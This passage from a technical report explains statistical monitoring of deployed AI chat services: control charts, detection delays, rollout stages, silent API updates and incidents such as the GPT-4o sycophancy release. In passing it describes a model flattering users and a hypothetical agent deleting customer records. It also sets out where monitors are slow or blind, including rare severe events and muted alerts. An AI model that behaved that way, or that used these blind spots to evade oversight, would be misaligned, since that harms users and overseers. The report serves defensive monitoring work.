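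A single factor works only while the mix of users stays the same. Suppose the new detector flags as many consumer conversations as the old one but 50% more developer conversations. At the usual mix, the old detector flags 800 consumer and 1,200 developer conversations per million and the new one flags 800 and 1,800, so the overall factor is 1.30. If a promotion raises developers' share of traffic to 30%, the old detector would flag 2,500 conversations per million and the new one 3,400, but multiplying 2,500 by 1.30 gives only 3,250. Separate factors for consumers and developers avoid this error.

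The control limits need updating too. If the underlying flag rate still varies by 6.3% from day to day, a baseline of 2,600 flags has a standard deviation of about 172, and the 3-sigma band widens from 402 flags to about 516. The team should also read the 20 conversations that only the old detector flagged, since the new one may no longer detect a kind of harm. Even a factor of 1.00 can conceal this loss if an equal number of new flags of another kind replace the lost ones.

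A detector can perform differently on a new model even when the detector itself hasn't changed. The new model may write longer answers or quote harmful requests back to the user before refusing them, and a detector that scores answers may flag more of these harmless conversations. Both the live comparison and the replay will then show more flags for the new model. Someone has to read a sample of the flagged conversations to tell whether the answers have become more harmful.

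If several things change at once, the team can use the tests together. Suppose it puts half the accounts on a new model, installs the new detector for everyone, and averages the results over two weeks. The new model has 3,120 flags per million conversations and the old one has 2,860. Dividing both by 1.30 gives the equivalent rates under the old detector, 2,400 and 2,200. The rate for accounts still on the old model is therefore 10% above the baseline of 2,000, which must come from a change in use, and the new model adds another 9%. A replay can then show how much of that 9% remains when the users' messages are the same.

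This only works if someone has measured the detector separately. *AI Assurance* (2026), a testing guide for companies, rates changing the model and prompt together as the riskiest kind of update and calls for testing each part by itself first. The same reasoning applies to detectors, so it is safer to install a new detector a few weeks before or after a new model.

### What a small first stage can detect

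Companies often release a new version to a small share of users first and watch for problems. If the hypothetical service gives the new model to 5% of its accounts, that group produces 50,000 conversations and about 100 flags a day. If flags are independent, the daily count has a standard deviation of 10, so it has to change by 30 flags, or 30%, to reach three standard deviations.

Clustering can make this much worse, depending on its cause. News stories and other events that raise everyone's flag rate on the same day also affect the old version's accounts, so a side-by-side comparison largely removes their effect. The comparison doesn't help when a few accounts each produce many flags, because each of those accounts is in only one group. In the worst case, the variance within the small group is still nine times the mean, and the smallest detectable change triples.

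The table shows how large a change between the old and new versions must be to reach three standard deviations. In the first row, this change is slightly more than 30% because the old version's count is also uncertain.

| Share on the new version | Duration | Expected flags, new version | Detectable change, independent flags | Detectable change, variance nine times the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
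| 5% | 1 day | 100 | 31% | 92% |
| 20% | 1 day | 400 | 17% | 50% |
| 50% | 1 day | 1,000 | 13% | 40% |
| 5% | 7 days | 700 | 12% | 35% |
| 20% | 7 days | 2,800 | 6% | 19% |
| 50% | 7 days | 7,000 | 5% | 15% |

A change of exactly the listed size would exceed the limit only about half the time, so these figures are optimistic. Giving 5% of users the new version for a week is more informative than giving it to half the users for a day, and it exposes fewer conversations to a possible fault (350,000 instead of 500,000).

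Even a week is too short to detect some important changes. If the new model doubles the number of harmful conversations, total flags rise by only 4.5%, as in the earlier example of an overnight doubling. If flags are independent, detecting that rise would take about 47 days with 5% of traffic on the new model, and about nine days with 50%.

Reading the flags is much faster. A 5% stage produces about 700 flags in a week, which a small team can review. Normally about 32 of them would be harmful, and if harmful cases doubled, about 63 would be. If the cases are independent, 63 is more than five standard deviations above normal, because the reviewers have removed the harmless flags that hid the rise.

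### Muting alerts during a release

Some teams turn off alerts on their main measures during a release. The argument for this is that everyone already knows why the numbers are moving, and repeated alerts distract the people checking whether the new version works.

New harms are especially likely to appear during a release, when nobody knows much about the model and people are looking for ways around its refusals. Misuse unrelated to the release also continues. If the team mutes alerts for two weeks and then adopts the new level as its baseline, that baseline will include any harm that began in those two weeks.

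Keeping the old limits after a model update is risky. *Recursive Governance* (2026) discusses monitors that compare an AI agent's reasoning with a stored pattern of its normal reasoning. After an update, that pattern no longer applies, so the monitor may raise false alarms or, worse, appear to work when it doesn't. The paper's remedy is to suspend the agent until it passes a new validation and the monitor has a new baseline. This might suit a bank with one agent that approves payments, but a chat service with a million daily conversations can't shut down for every update.

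A more practical alternative is to give each model version its own alert limits. Suppose 20% of accounts have the new model, so the team expects 400 flags from them and 1,600 from the rest. A misuse campaign unrelated to the release adds 500 flags, 100 among the new model's accounts and 400 among the others. A team that had muted its alerts would get no warning. With separate limits, the old model's count of 2,000 is outside its band of about 326 flags, so the alert goes out as usual. Both groups are 25% above expectation, which suggests that the release is not the cause.

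Suppose people find a trick that works only on the new model, raising that model's flags from 400 to 600. The service's total is then 2,200, which is inside the usual band, so even unmuted alerts on the total would miss the increase. The new model's own band is about 97 flags either side of 400, so 600 is clearly outside it.

Separate limits stop working this way once everybody has the new version, because nobody is left on the old one for comparison. Keeping a few per cent of accounts on the old version for another week or two helps, although it means paying to run both.

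### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, over 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered its users, agreed with their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through the company's checks.

The model did well on OpenAI's offline evaluations, which are tests on prepared prompts. A small number of users also tried it in an A/B test, a live comparison of versions, and seemed to like it. But some of the expert testers who tried the model before launch said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, so it had to weigh this impression against favourable numbers. It decided to launch, which it later called "the wrong call".

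The A/B test failed because it relied on ratings, preferences and usage, and people often like a model that agrees with them. Training had also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as one of its rewards, so the test partly measured something the company had already trained the model to improve. A larger or longer test would have produced the same result with more confidence. Counting flags for disallowed content would probably not have helped either, since flattery isn't disallowed.

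By Sunday 27 April, three days after the release began, OpenAI had recognized the problem from early usage, internal signals and user feedback. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. By then the update had reached all ChatGPT users, who numbered 500 million a week according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

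Afterwards, OpenAI added tests for sycophancy to its release process and said it would block launches over behaviour problems even when A/B test results were good. It also promised to give more weight to testers' impressions and to consider an extra stage where volunteers try a model and report back.

### Anthropic's three bugs of August and September 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a problem that took much longer to recognize. From 5 August, an error sent about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers meant for much longer conversations, and the answers got worse. Changes on 25 and 26 August introduced two more bugs. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the other sometimes made the system discard the most likely next word. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company spread traffic across its servers made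 the first bug much more common. That bug affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on 31 August.

None of this involved a new model, so a team that checked only its list of model releases would not have found the cause. A team's record of changes also has to include routing, hardware and the software that runs the model.

Anthropic's benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance measures and trials of changes on a small group did not show the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and can still pass a test. Users noticed in early August, but their complaints were hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback. The company opened an investigation in late August, about three weeks after the first bug appeared. Its privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. The public incident log, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025),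 reported on 12 September that the company had identified the causes.

A fault like the first one is hard to see in averages over all traffic. On the invented service, 0.8% of traffic is 8,000 conversations, which normally produce 16 flags. If a server fault triples that number, the total rises by 32, far too little to notice. If the team counts flags by the server that handled the conversation, the faulty server's group has 48 flags instead of 16, which is eight standard deviations above normal if flags are independent. Routing at Anthropic also tended to send a user's later messages to the same wrong server, so some people had a much worse experience than average. About 30% of the Claude Code users active in that period had at least one message misrouted.

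Anthropic responded by developing evaluations that better distinguish working systems from broken ones, and said it would run quality tests continuously on the live service. It also added a check for unexpected characters to its release process.

A similar case occurred in spring 2026, this time in the software around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about its programming tool to three changes. On 4 March the company reduced the default amount of reasoning. On 26 March it introduced a bug that made the model repeatedly lose its earlier reasoning, and on 16 April it added an instruction to keep answers short. The changes affected different users at different times, so their combined effect looked like a vague general decline. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that symptoms varied widely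 depending on when people used the tool and which features they relied on.

The complaints again looked like ordinary variation at first, and neither Anthropic's evaluations nor its staff's use reproduced the problems. An unrelated experiment hid the reasoning bug in most staff sessions. The instruction to be brief had passed several weeks of testing and went out with a new model, Opus 4.7. The company found a 3% drop on one evaluation only when it ran a broader set, removing one line of the instructions at a time. Anthropic now promises more gradual releases, with a waiting period for changes that might reduce quality, and wants more of its staff to use the public version.

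### Changes that nobody announces

A team that rents its model from another company may not know when a release happens. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined the public documentation of nine companies that sell access to their models. One person did the scoring, and a co-author checked the evidence afterwards. All nine companies offer dated or numbered versions, but only five document a way to stay on one version, and only two publish a central list showing which version each general model name refers to. None lets outsiders confirm that the model being served is the one in the published safety tests. A company can also change a safety classifier, a system prompt or its routing without changing the model.

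Customers can look for such changes by sending the same prompt repeatedly. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x" and asked for one token (a word or part of a word) and the model's probabilities for the most likely tokens. These probabilities vary slightly from one request to the next, so the researchers compared the average over each set of 24 replies with the average over the previous 24. They checked 189 services every hour for more than four months and reported a change only when the difference was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and also large in absolute terms.

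The researchers found 37 suspected changes in 29 services, or a little less than one per service per year. Nobody confirmed any of them. Two companies replied that they couldn't share details, and one added that it made changes regularly. The method costs about 14 cents a year per service at GPT-4.1 prices, but only 23% of the services the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, provide the probabilities it requires.

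A newer method, described in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), needs only the text of the reply. It searches for prompts to which a model has two almost equally likely first tokens. At the least random setting, the model alternates between them, and even a tiny change in the model can make it return the same one every time. Over 23 days, this method found lasting changes in 8 of 53 services. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of the eight, in which the provider had redirected requests for a Mistral model to a different, larger model.

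Other tests use longer answers. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) compares the range of answers to a fixed set of prompts over time. In controlled trials, this method detected changes of model, version and numerical precision. If the model's weights are public, a customer can also run a genuine copy and compare it with the rented service, as *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) does.

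These methods detect that something has changed, but not whether it matters. The probability method can detect a single step of additional training, but it can't distinguish a new model from new hardware. If every detection alerted the person on duty, most of the alerts would be false alarms. It makes more sense to record each detection next to the team's own releases and use it to start a replay test. If flags later jump, the person on duty can then check whether the rented model changed that day.

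## Setting the alarm threshold

The control limits in the examples so far were three standard deviations from the baseline. Three is a convention, and a team could choose two or four instead. On the invented service, which expects 2,000 flags a day with a standard deviation of 134, limits at two standard deviations would cause an alert on about one ordinary day in 22, and limits at four would cause one on about one in 16,000.

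Statisticians describe the effect of an alarm threshold with two averages. The average run length is the average time a monitor runs before it raises a false alarm. The detection delay is the average time between a real change and the alert for it. Setting the threshold further from the normal range lengthens both, so a team must decide how many false alarms to accept in order to detect real changes sooner.

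### Judging each day by itself

A Shewhart chart compares each day's count with fixed limits and ignores earlier days. If ordinary counts follow a normal distribution, 0.27% of them are more than three standard deviations from the baseline, so limits set at that distance give an average run length of 1/0.0027, or about 370 days. Individual runs vary a lot. Half of them end in a false alarm within about 256 days, and a new chart has roughly a one-in-thirteen chance of a false alarm in its first month.

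Now suppose a lasting change adds 134 flags a day, which is one standard deviation. The new average is two standard deviations below the upper limit, so the count has only a 2.3% chance of passing the limit on any given day. The alarm therefore takes about 44 days to go off on average, by which time the service has had almost 5,900 extra flags.

### Adding up small departures

Most of those 44 days have counts above the baseline, and a person looking at a graph would probably notice this long before any single day passed the limit. A CUSUM chart (short for cumulative sum) makes this kind of judgement systematic. It first converts each day's count into *z*(*t*), the number of standard deviations above or below that day's baseline, and then updates a running total:

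*S*(*t*) = max(0, *S*(*t* − 1) + *z*(*t*) − *k*)

The total starts at zero, and the team gets an alert when it exceeds a threshold *h*. *Statistical Process Control* (Bourazas, 2026), a set of university lecture slides, explains why the formula subtracts *k* and resets negative totals to zero. Without *k*, the total would wander further and further from zero by chance. Subtracting *k* every day pulls it back down unless the counts are persistently high. Without the reset, a quiet month could leave the total below zero, and a later rise would take longer to trigger an alert.

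The usual choice for *k* is half the shift the team wants to detect. With *k* = 0.5, the total on average falls by 0.5 a day when nothing has changed and rises by 0.5 a day after an increase of one standard deviation.

Here is a short series from the invented service, with *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 5. A lasting rise of about one standard deviation begins on day 4.

| Day | Flags above or below baseline | *z* | *S* |
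|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −67 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | +107 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 3 | −27 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 4 | +188 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| 5 | +27 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 6 | +241 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 7 | +121 | 0.9 | 2.3 |
| 8 | +201 | 1.5 | 3.3 |
| 9 | −27 | −0.2 | 2.6 |
| 10 | +268 | 2.0 | 4.1 |
| 11 | +147 | 1.1 | 4.7 |
| 12 | +174 | 1.3 | 5.5 |

On day 6, for example, the total is 0.6 + 1.8 − 0.5 = 1.9. It passes 5 on day 12, the ninth day of the rise. No day's value is more than two standard deviations above the baseline, so a Shewhart chart would not have raised an alert.

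The running total also helps whoever investigates the alert. The change probably began on the day after the total was last zero, which is day 4 here. The average excess since then, 149 flags a day, estimates the size of the change but tends to be a little high, because an alert is more likely just after some high days.

The formula above detects only rises. A second total, with the sign of *z* reversed, detects falls, which can mean that the detector has stopped working. The delays below are for charts that check both directions, and come from a textbook chapter, *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*. This report converts the chapter's shifts into flags on the invented service. A delay of 1 means an alert on the first day of the change.

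| Lasting shift, in standard deviations | Extra flags a day | Shewhart, average days to an alert | CUSUM (*k* = 0.5, *h* = 5), average days to an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarms) | 0 | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 67 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 134 | 44 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 268 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 402 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 536 | 1.2 | 2.0 |

For a rise of one standard deviation, CUSUM is about four times as fast as the Shewhart chart and raises fewer false alarms. The Shewhart column follows directly from the normal distribution, but the CUSUM column needs a numerical calculation. The statistics program JMP gives the same values for it, a run length of 465.44 and a delay of 10.38. It is also possible to check them by hand with an approximation that Bourazas gives for a CUSUM in one direction:

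average run length ≈ (e^(2*kb*) − 2*kb* − 1) / (2*k*²), where *b* = *h* + 1.166.

Replacing *k* with *k* minus the size of the shift turns this into a formula for the delay, which is 10.3 days for a shift of one standard deviation.

The same formula gives a longer delay for the earlier example, in which harmful conversations double overnight from 100 to 200. The doubling adds only 90 flags a day, or 0.67 standard deviations. A CUSUM would take about 21 days to detect it and a Shewhart chart about 100. Tuning the CUSUM to smaller shifts, with *k* = 0.25 and *h* raised to 8.585 to keep the run length about the same, only reduces the delay to 20 days. In the three weeks before the CUSUM detected the change, the service would have about 2,000 additional harmful conversations, so daily totals are a poor way to detect this kind of change, whichever chart the team uses.

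For large jumps the Shewhart chart is slightly faster, because one very high day is enough to trigger it. As Bourazas notes, it is equivalent to a CUSUM with *k* = 3 and *h* = 0, so it is ideal for a shift of six standard deviations, or about 800 flags a day. Many users of control charts therefore run both charts. Using the figures above, the pair would raise a false alarm about every 200 days at worst.

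A team that wants a single chart can use an exponentially weighted moving average, which blends each new count with the average so far. The version in the textbook chapter gives each new count a weight of 40%. It raises false alarms as rarely as the Shewhart chart, and it detects a shift of one standard deviation in 12.7 days and a shift of three in just under two days.

The team can also make CUSUM more sensitive when it has a reason to expect trouble. After a fix, for example, it can restart the total at *h*/2 instead of zero. If the fix failed and flags are still one standard deviation too high, the average delay falls from 10.4 days to 6.4. If the fix worked, the average run length falls only from 465 days to 430.

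### The price of fewer false alarms

A team that cares only about rises can compare the two charts at equal run lengths. The CUSUM thresholds in the next table come from Bourazas, and the delays follow from his formula and the normal distribution.

| Average run length (days) | Shewhart limit (standard deviations) | Shewhart delay for a one-standard-deviation rise | CUSUM *h* (*k* = 0.5) | CUSUM delay for the same rise |
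|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.05 | 7 days | 2.225 | 5 days |
| 100 | 2.33 | 11 days | 2.849 | 6 days |
| 200 | 2.58 | 17 days | 3.502 | 7 days |
| 500 | 2.88 | 33 days | 4.389 | 9 days |
| 1,000 | 3.09 | 55 days | 5.071 | 10 days |

A team that accepts a false alarm every 50 days gains little from CUSUM. CUSUM helps more when the team wants few false alarms. Lengthening the time between false alarms from 500 to 1,000 days adds 22 days to the Shewhart delay, but only slightly more than one day to the CUSUM delay.

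The reason is a classical result in the theory of detecting changes, which Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, applies to language models. For long run lengths, the shortest possible average delay is approximately

ln(average run length) / *D*,

where *D* measures how much evidence of the change each observation provides on average. CUSUM comes close to this limit when its increments match the true change. For a shift of one standard deviation in normal data, *D* is 0.5, so doubling the run length costs about 0.69/0.5, or 1.4 days. Improving the measure itself can matter much more, since doubling *D* roughly halves the delay.

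Itkin looks for changes inside a single answer and measures the delay as the number of tokens the model writes between the start of a false passage and the alert. At an average of one false alarm per 100 tokens, the formula gives a minimum delay of 1.3 tokens. A trained detector needed 11 to 13, and a simpler one that scored each token separately needed 31. But these delays include only the false passages that the detectors caught, and at this false-alarm rate every detector caught less than a third. When Itkin counted the misses as well, the delay was 56 to 66 tokens. A team testing an alarm on past incidents can also underestimate the delay if it averages over only the incidents that caused an alert.

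### When the textbook figures are wrong

The delays above hold if the team knows the baseline and standard deviation, counts are normally distributed, each day's departure from the baseline is independent of the previous day's, and the baseline doesn't rise with the counts. A 28-day rolling mean wouldn't meet the last condition, because by the tenth day it would have risen by almost a third of the increase.

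SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)*, a guide to a statistics program, notes that users are unlikely to know the true mean and standard deviation. If the team's estimate of the standard deviation is only 10% too low, its 3-sigma limits are really at 2.7 sigma, and the average run length falls from 370 days to about 144. Ignoring overdispersion also makes the estimate too low, by a larger amount.

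The normal distribution is a reasonable approximation for a total of 2,000 flags, but it works badly for small categories. Suppose one category averages four flags a day and the flags are independent. The standard deviation is 2, so the upper limit is 10. The normal distribution implies that an ordinary day exceeds that limit once in 741 days. The Poisson distribution, which is the correct one for counts of independent events, gives once in about 350. The lower limit would be −2, so no fall could ever reach it. Bourazas gives a CUSUM for such counts that adds up the flags themselves. To detect a rise from an average of λ₀ to λ₁, it subtracts

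*k* = (λ₁ − λ₀) / (ln λ₁ − ln λ₀)

each day. For a rise from four flags to eight, *k* is about 5.8.

Dependence between days is probably the most serious problem. A news story that raises the count on Tuesday is often still in the news on Wednesday, and CUSUM responds to several high days in a row. Bourazas applies a CUSUM with a nominal run length of 200 to data in which half of each day's departure from the mean carries over to the next day, and finds an actual run length of 38.

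The standard remedy is to fit a model that predicts each day's count partly from the previous day's, and to chart the prediction errors instead. These are approximately independent, so the usual thresholds apply again. But charting the errors slows detection of a lasting rise. After the first day, the model predicts half of the rise, so a rise of one standard deviation in the counts shifts the prediction errors by only 0.58 of their standard deviation. With *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 5, detection takes about 28 days instead of about 10.

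### Burn-rate alerts

Engineers who keep websites running often set alarms by deciding in advance how many failures they will tolerate, rather than by checking whether today is unusual. An alert goes out when failures are using up that allowance too quickly. Google's *Alerting on SLOs* describes the method. An SLO, or service-level objective, is a target such as "99.9% of requests succeed over 30 days". The allowance, called the error budget, is the remaining 0.1%.

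The invented service handles 30 million conversations in 30 days, so a target of answering 99.9% of them without a technical failure allows a budget of 30,000 failures. The burn rate is the current failure rate divided by the allowed one. The budget lasts 30 days at a burn rate of 1, three days at a burn rate of 10, and 43 minutes in a complete outage.

The simplest rule sends an alert whenever the failure rate over the past ten minutes reaches 0.1%. Google calculates that this rule could send 144 alerts a day while the service still met its target. Requiring the problem to last ten continuous minutes isn't much better, because a service that fails completely for five minutes out of every ten would never trigger an alert, even though each outage uses almost 12% of the failure the target allows in a month.

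Google instead recommends several windows with different burn rates. A page is an urgent notice to the person on call, while a ticket can wait until the next working day. The last column applies the rates to the invented service.

| Long window | Short window | Burn rate | Budget spent | Notice | Failures before the notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 5 minutes | 14.4 | 2% | Page | 600 |
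| 6 hours | 30 minutes | 6 | 5% | Page | 1,500 |
| 24 hours | 2 hours | 3 | 10% | Ticket | 3,000 |
| 3 days | 6 hours | 1 | 10% | Ticket | 3,000 |

The 14.4 comes from the length of the month. Thirty days have 720 hours, and 2% of 720 is 14.4, so using 2% of the month's budget in one hour means using 14.4 hours' worth of failures. The invented service has about 41,700 conversations an hour, and 14.4 times 0.1% of them is about 600 failures, which is 2% of the monthly budget of 30,000.

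The slower windows catch problems that the fast one would miss. For instance, if the only alert used a one-hour window and fired at a burn rate of 36, a service could run at 35 without triggering it and use up its budget in less than a day.

An alert is sent only if the failure rate is above the limit in both the long and the short window. The long window shows that enough failures have occurred to matter, and the short one shows that they are still occurring. In Google's example, 15% of requests fail for ten minutes. The alert starts about five minutes after the failures begin and stops about five minutes after they end. With the one-hour window alone, the alert would have lasted an hour.

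The method suits harms that are frequent, individually minor and easy to correct. If the assistant refuses a harmless request, the user can rephrase it, so a team can reasonably decide that refusing 0.1% of harmless requests is acceptable and refusing 0.5% is not. It would make no sense to set a monthly allowance for instructions on making a nerve agent, or for agents deleting customers' records, and raise an alert only after 2% of it had been used.

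Google discusses a milder version of this problem. A 99.9% target allows a service with ten requests an hour only seven failures a month. A single failure produces a burn rate of 100 for that hour, far above the threshold for paging someone. Reducing the alert's sensitivity usually makes sense. But if every request is valuable and can't be repeated, a team may want to investigate each failure, and Google notes that the alert then arrives too late.

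Budgets also work badly for flags. Suppose a team allows up to 0.25% of conversations to be flagged, when the usual share is 0.20%. The fast alert would go out only when 3.6% were flagged, or 18 times the usual share. The three-day alert would go out after a 25% rise, but since most flags are wrong, the cause might only be a new topic among harmless users. If a team sets a very generous target, the fast alert may never go out. With a 90% target, even a complete outage uses only 1.4% of the monthly budget in an hour, which is too little to trigger it.

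### Five hundred charts

Most teams monitor more than one count, and with enough charts, false alarms can keep reviewers busy even if each threshold is set carefully. For example, tracking 20 categories of harm in 25 countries produces 500 daily counts. If each count has a Shewhart chart that gives a false alarm once every 370 days on average, the team can expect 500/370, or about 1.35, false alarms a day, which is more than 490 a year. If the charts are independent, about three days in four will have at least one false alarm.

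The obvious solution is to widen the limits. If the team wants only one false alarm a month from all 500 charts together, each chart needs a run length of 15,000 days. The Shewhart limits must then widen to about four standard deviations, which increases the delay in detecting a rise of one standard deviation from 44 days to about 700. For CUSUM, *h* rises to about 8.5 and the delay increases from 10 days to 17. This smaller increase is perhaps the best argument for CUSUM on a large dashboard, although the figures assume a normal distribution, which real counts are least likely to follow that far from the mean.

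Another solution is false-discovery control, which limits the expected share of alerts that are false rather than the number of false alarms per chart. The most common version is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. Each day, the team calculates a p-value for every chart, which is the probability that an ordinary count would be at least as far from its baseline as today's. It sorts the 500 p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with a cut-off of its rank × 0.10 / 500, where 0.10 is the share of false alerts the team will accept. It then finds the largest p-value that is below its cut-off and sends alerts for that chart and every chart with a smaller p-value.

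| Rank | p-value | Cut-off | Alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00005 | 0.0002 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.0003 | 0.0004 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.0005 | 0.0006 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.0011 | 0.0008 | No |
| 5 | 0.0025 | 0.0010 | No |

Ordinary 3-sigma limits would have triggered alerts for all five. The procedure requires stronger evidence when only one chart looks unusual than when many do, which makes sense because a real change in one category often affects several countries.

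The 10% is the share of alerts that are false, averaged over days, with a day without alerts counted as 0%, so more than one in ten of all alerts can be false. On days when nothing has changed, any alert is false, and the procedure still sends at least one on about 10% of those days. If a real change occurs once a month, the team will have about three days with false alerts for every day with a true one. This is still far better than 40 false alarms a month.

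The standard guarantee also requires the charts to be independent or related in certain ways. A worldwide news story can raise the same category in all 25 countries at once, and the team would do better to treat that as one alert than as 25.

### Betting against "no change"

All these methods need a measure chosen in advance, but a new harm may not affect anything the team chose to measure. In *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) try to let the monitor learn what to measure while it runs, while still controlling false alarms. False alarms are a danger here because a program free to search for differences will always find some. Zhou and colleagues therefore use an e-detector, which treats monitoring as a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed.

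Before each new observation arrives, the program chooses a score that it expects to be higher if there has been a change. When the observation arrives, the return *r* is its score minus the average score of ordinary data. The program invests one new dollar at every step and stakes a fraction λ of its money, so its total wealth is

*M*(*t*) = (1 + *M*(*t* − 1)) × (1 + λ(*t*) *r*(*t*)).

For example, if the detector has $10, receives another $1, bets half the total and sees a return of 0.4, its wealth becomes $11 × 1.2, or $13.20. It sends an alert when its wealth reaches $1/α. For an average run length of at least 370, α is 1/370 and the threshold is $370.

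The guarantee holds because the average return is zero when nothing has changed, so no betting strategy can be expected to end with more than the total invested, which is one dollar per step. An alert requires a wealth of 1/α dollars, so on average the program must have invested at least that much, and therefore run for at least 1/α steps, before it alerts. The wealth would reach $370 on step 370 if every return were exactly zero, and on step 23 if every return were 0.4.

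This argument doesn't require a normal distribution, and the program can change its score at any time, provided it sets each score before receiving the observation. Time is counted in observations rather than days, so if a team scores 100 sampled conversations a day and wants no more than one false alarm a year on average, the threshold is 36,500.

In practice, nobody knows the average score of ordinary data exactly, so Zhou and colleagues estimate it from a calibration set, a sample of data from before monitoring begins. The program must never use this set to choose its scores. Zhou and colleagues prove that the guarantee holds in the limit as the calibration set grows. In simulations, 30 examples were enough. False alarms were rarer than the guarantee required, except when a calibration set of only ten examples was combined with a target run length of 10,000.

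One of the adaptive monitors tested trained a classifier on embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the content of a text or image) to distinguish recent data from older data. Another had a language model propose yes/no questions whose answers seemed to be changing. An ensemble averaged the wealth of those two. For comparison, fixed monitors measured distance from typical data or similarity to a written description of a possible change.

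The first test used restaurant reviews, and the share that mentioned ambience rose from 52% to 88%. The monitor that proposed questions was the fastest apart from one given the true direction of the change, which was only slightly faster. The question it learned was whether the review mentioned ambience. A fixed monitor with a written description of the correct topic was slow, which suggests that even a team that guesses the right danger may describe it badly. In tests on bird photographs, either the share with yellow bills rose from 17% to 64% or the share with white crowns rose from 30% to 95%. The ensemble was the fastest in these tests, and the question-proposing monitor was second.

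The third test is closest to ordinary monitoring. At the University of California, San Francisco, an AI scribe drafts notes of medical appointments, which doctors then correct. The researchers compared the edits doctors made to rheumatology notes from the 60 days before and after an update to the scribe's model. All the adaptive monitors detected the change faster than the fixed ones. This time the ensemble and the embedding monitor did best, probably because the update changed the whole structure of the drafts. The proposed questions were more useful for working out what had changed. On average, the answer to questions about unneeded material in the drafts was "yes" for 79% of notes before the update and 60% after it. Rheumatologists also reported that the new drafts were more concise.

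The comparison has weaknesses. The fixed monitors used a different statistical method and had to split the 30 calibration examples between two purposes, which may have slowed them down. Because of the cost, the researchers ran the monitors that use a language model only 30 times per test and inferred their false-alarm rate from that of the other monitors instead of measuring it. The streams were also short, with at most 300 observations after the change, and the known shifts were large. A rise in harmful conversations from 0.01% to 0.02% of traffic would be much harder to detect.

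Cost could matter too, at a median of $13.59 for a stream of 250 medical notes, or about five cents a note. Zhou and colleagues also warn that a question may describe something that only accompanies the real cause, and that the guarantee fails if the language model answering the questions changes during monitoring. A team renting that model can't rule out such a change, given the unannounced model updates described earlier.

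### Conversations that depend on each other

Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues that monitoring of this kind should become a standard part of running a language model. Users, information sources, tools and refusal rules all change after release, so operators need to check whether the system still behaves as it did. Xie proposes scoring each interaction for something that matters, such as safety or reliability, and raising an alarm when a statistic based on all the scores so far passes a threshold. The article contributes to a discussion among statisticians and reports no experiments. Xie bases the case for sequential methods on their long use elsewhere and on an analysis of what makes language models different.

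The main difference is that each observation can depend on earlier ones. A user rewrites a request in response to a refusal, and an agent chooses its next step based on a tool's output. Many statistical guarantees assume that the order of observations does not matter, which is clearly untrue here. Xie therefore recommends monitoring the whole history of an interaction and looking for changes in how the system behaves given what came before.

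E-detectors can handle dependent observations in principle, because the guarantee only requires that the expected return, given everything seen so far, is not above zero. But Zhou and colleagues' practical version assumes that ordinary observations are independent and always come from the same distribution as the calibration set. Ordinary traffic on the invented service changes every weekend. A monitor that searches for any difference between recent and older data could easily learn to detect that change, so the team would have to compare weekends with weekends and weekdays with weekdays, as it does when it builds a baseline.

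Whichever method a team chooses, it can test the expected run length on its own history. One chart with a run length of 370 days should produce about one false alarm a year, which is too few to check. But 500 charts produce 182,500 daily results a year, of which about 490 should be false alarms at that run length. If the team replays last year's data without known incidents and gets 1,500 alerts, the actual average run length is about 122 days. The team can then widen the limits until the replay gives an acceptable number of alerts. It should first read a sample of the 1,500, because some may be real changes that nobody noticed at the time.

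## Rare high-impact actions when the overall rate is stable

Suppose the invented service lets its model act for users, and the model deletes a small company's customer records while tidying a database. The detector flags the conversation, raising the day's total of flagged conversations from 2,000 to 2,001. The standard deviation of the daily total is 134, so the team could not detect this increase on a chart of the total, wherever it set the limits.

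Random review doesn't help much either. If reviewers read 10,000 of the day's million conversations, they have a 1% chance of seeing the deletion. Reading only flagged conversations is better, but a team that opens 100 of the 2,000 flags has only a 5% chance of finding it.

### Why a stable rate doesn't show stable risk

The harm a service does depends on how bad each event is as well as on how many there are. A flag rate counts every flag once, however bad the event, so the rate can stay the same while the harm grows.

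Total harm can rise sharply while the number of flags barely changes. Suppose an ordinary harmful conversation, such as one that produces a fraudulent message, does one unit of harm, and a grave event does 100,000. The service's 100 ordinary cases a day then do 100 units of harm, and one grave event a year adds a daily average of 274. If grave events become four times as frequent, average daily harm rises from 374 units to 1,196, but the service gets only three more flags a year.

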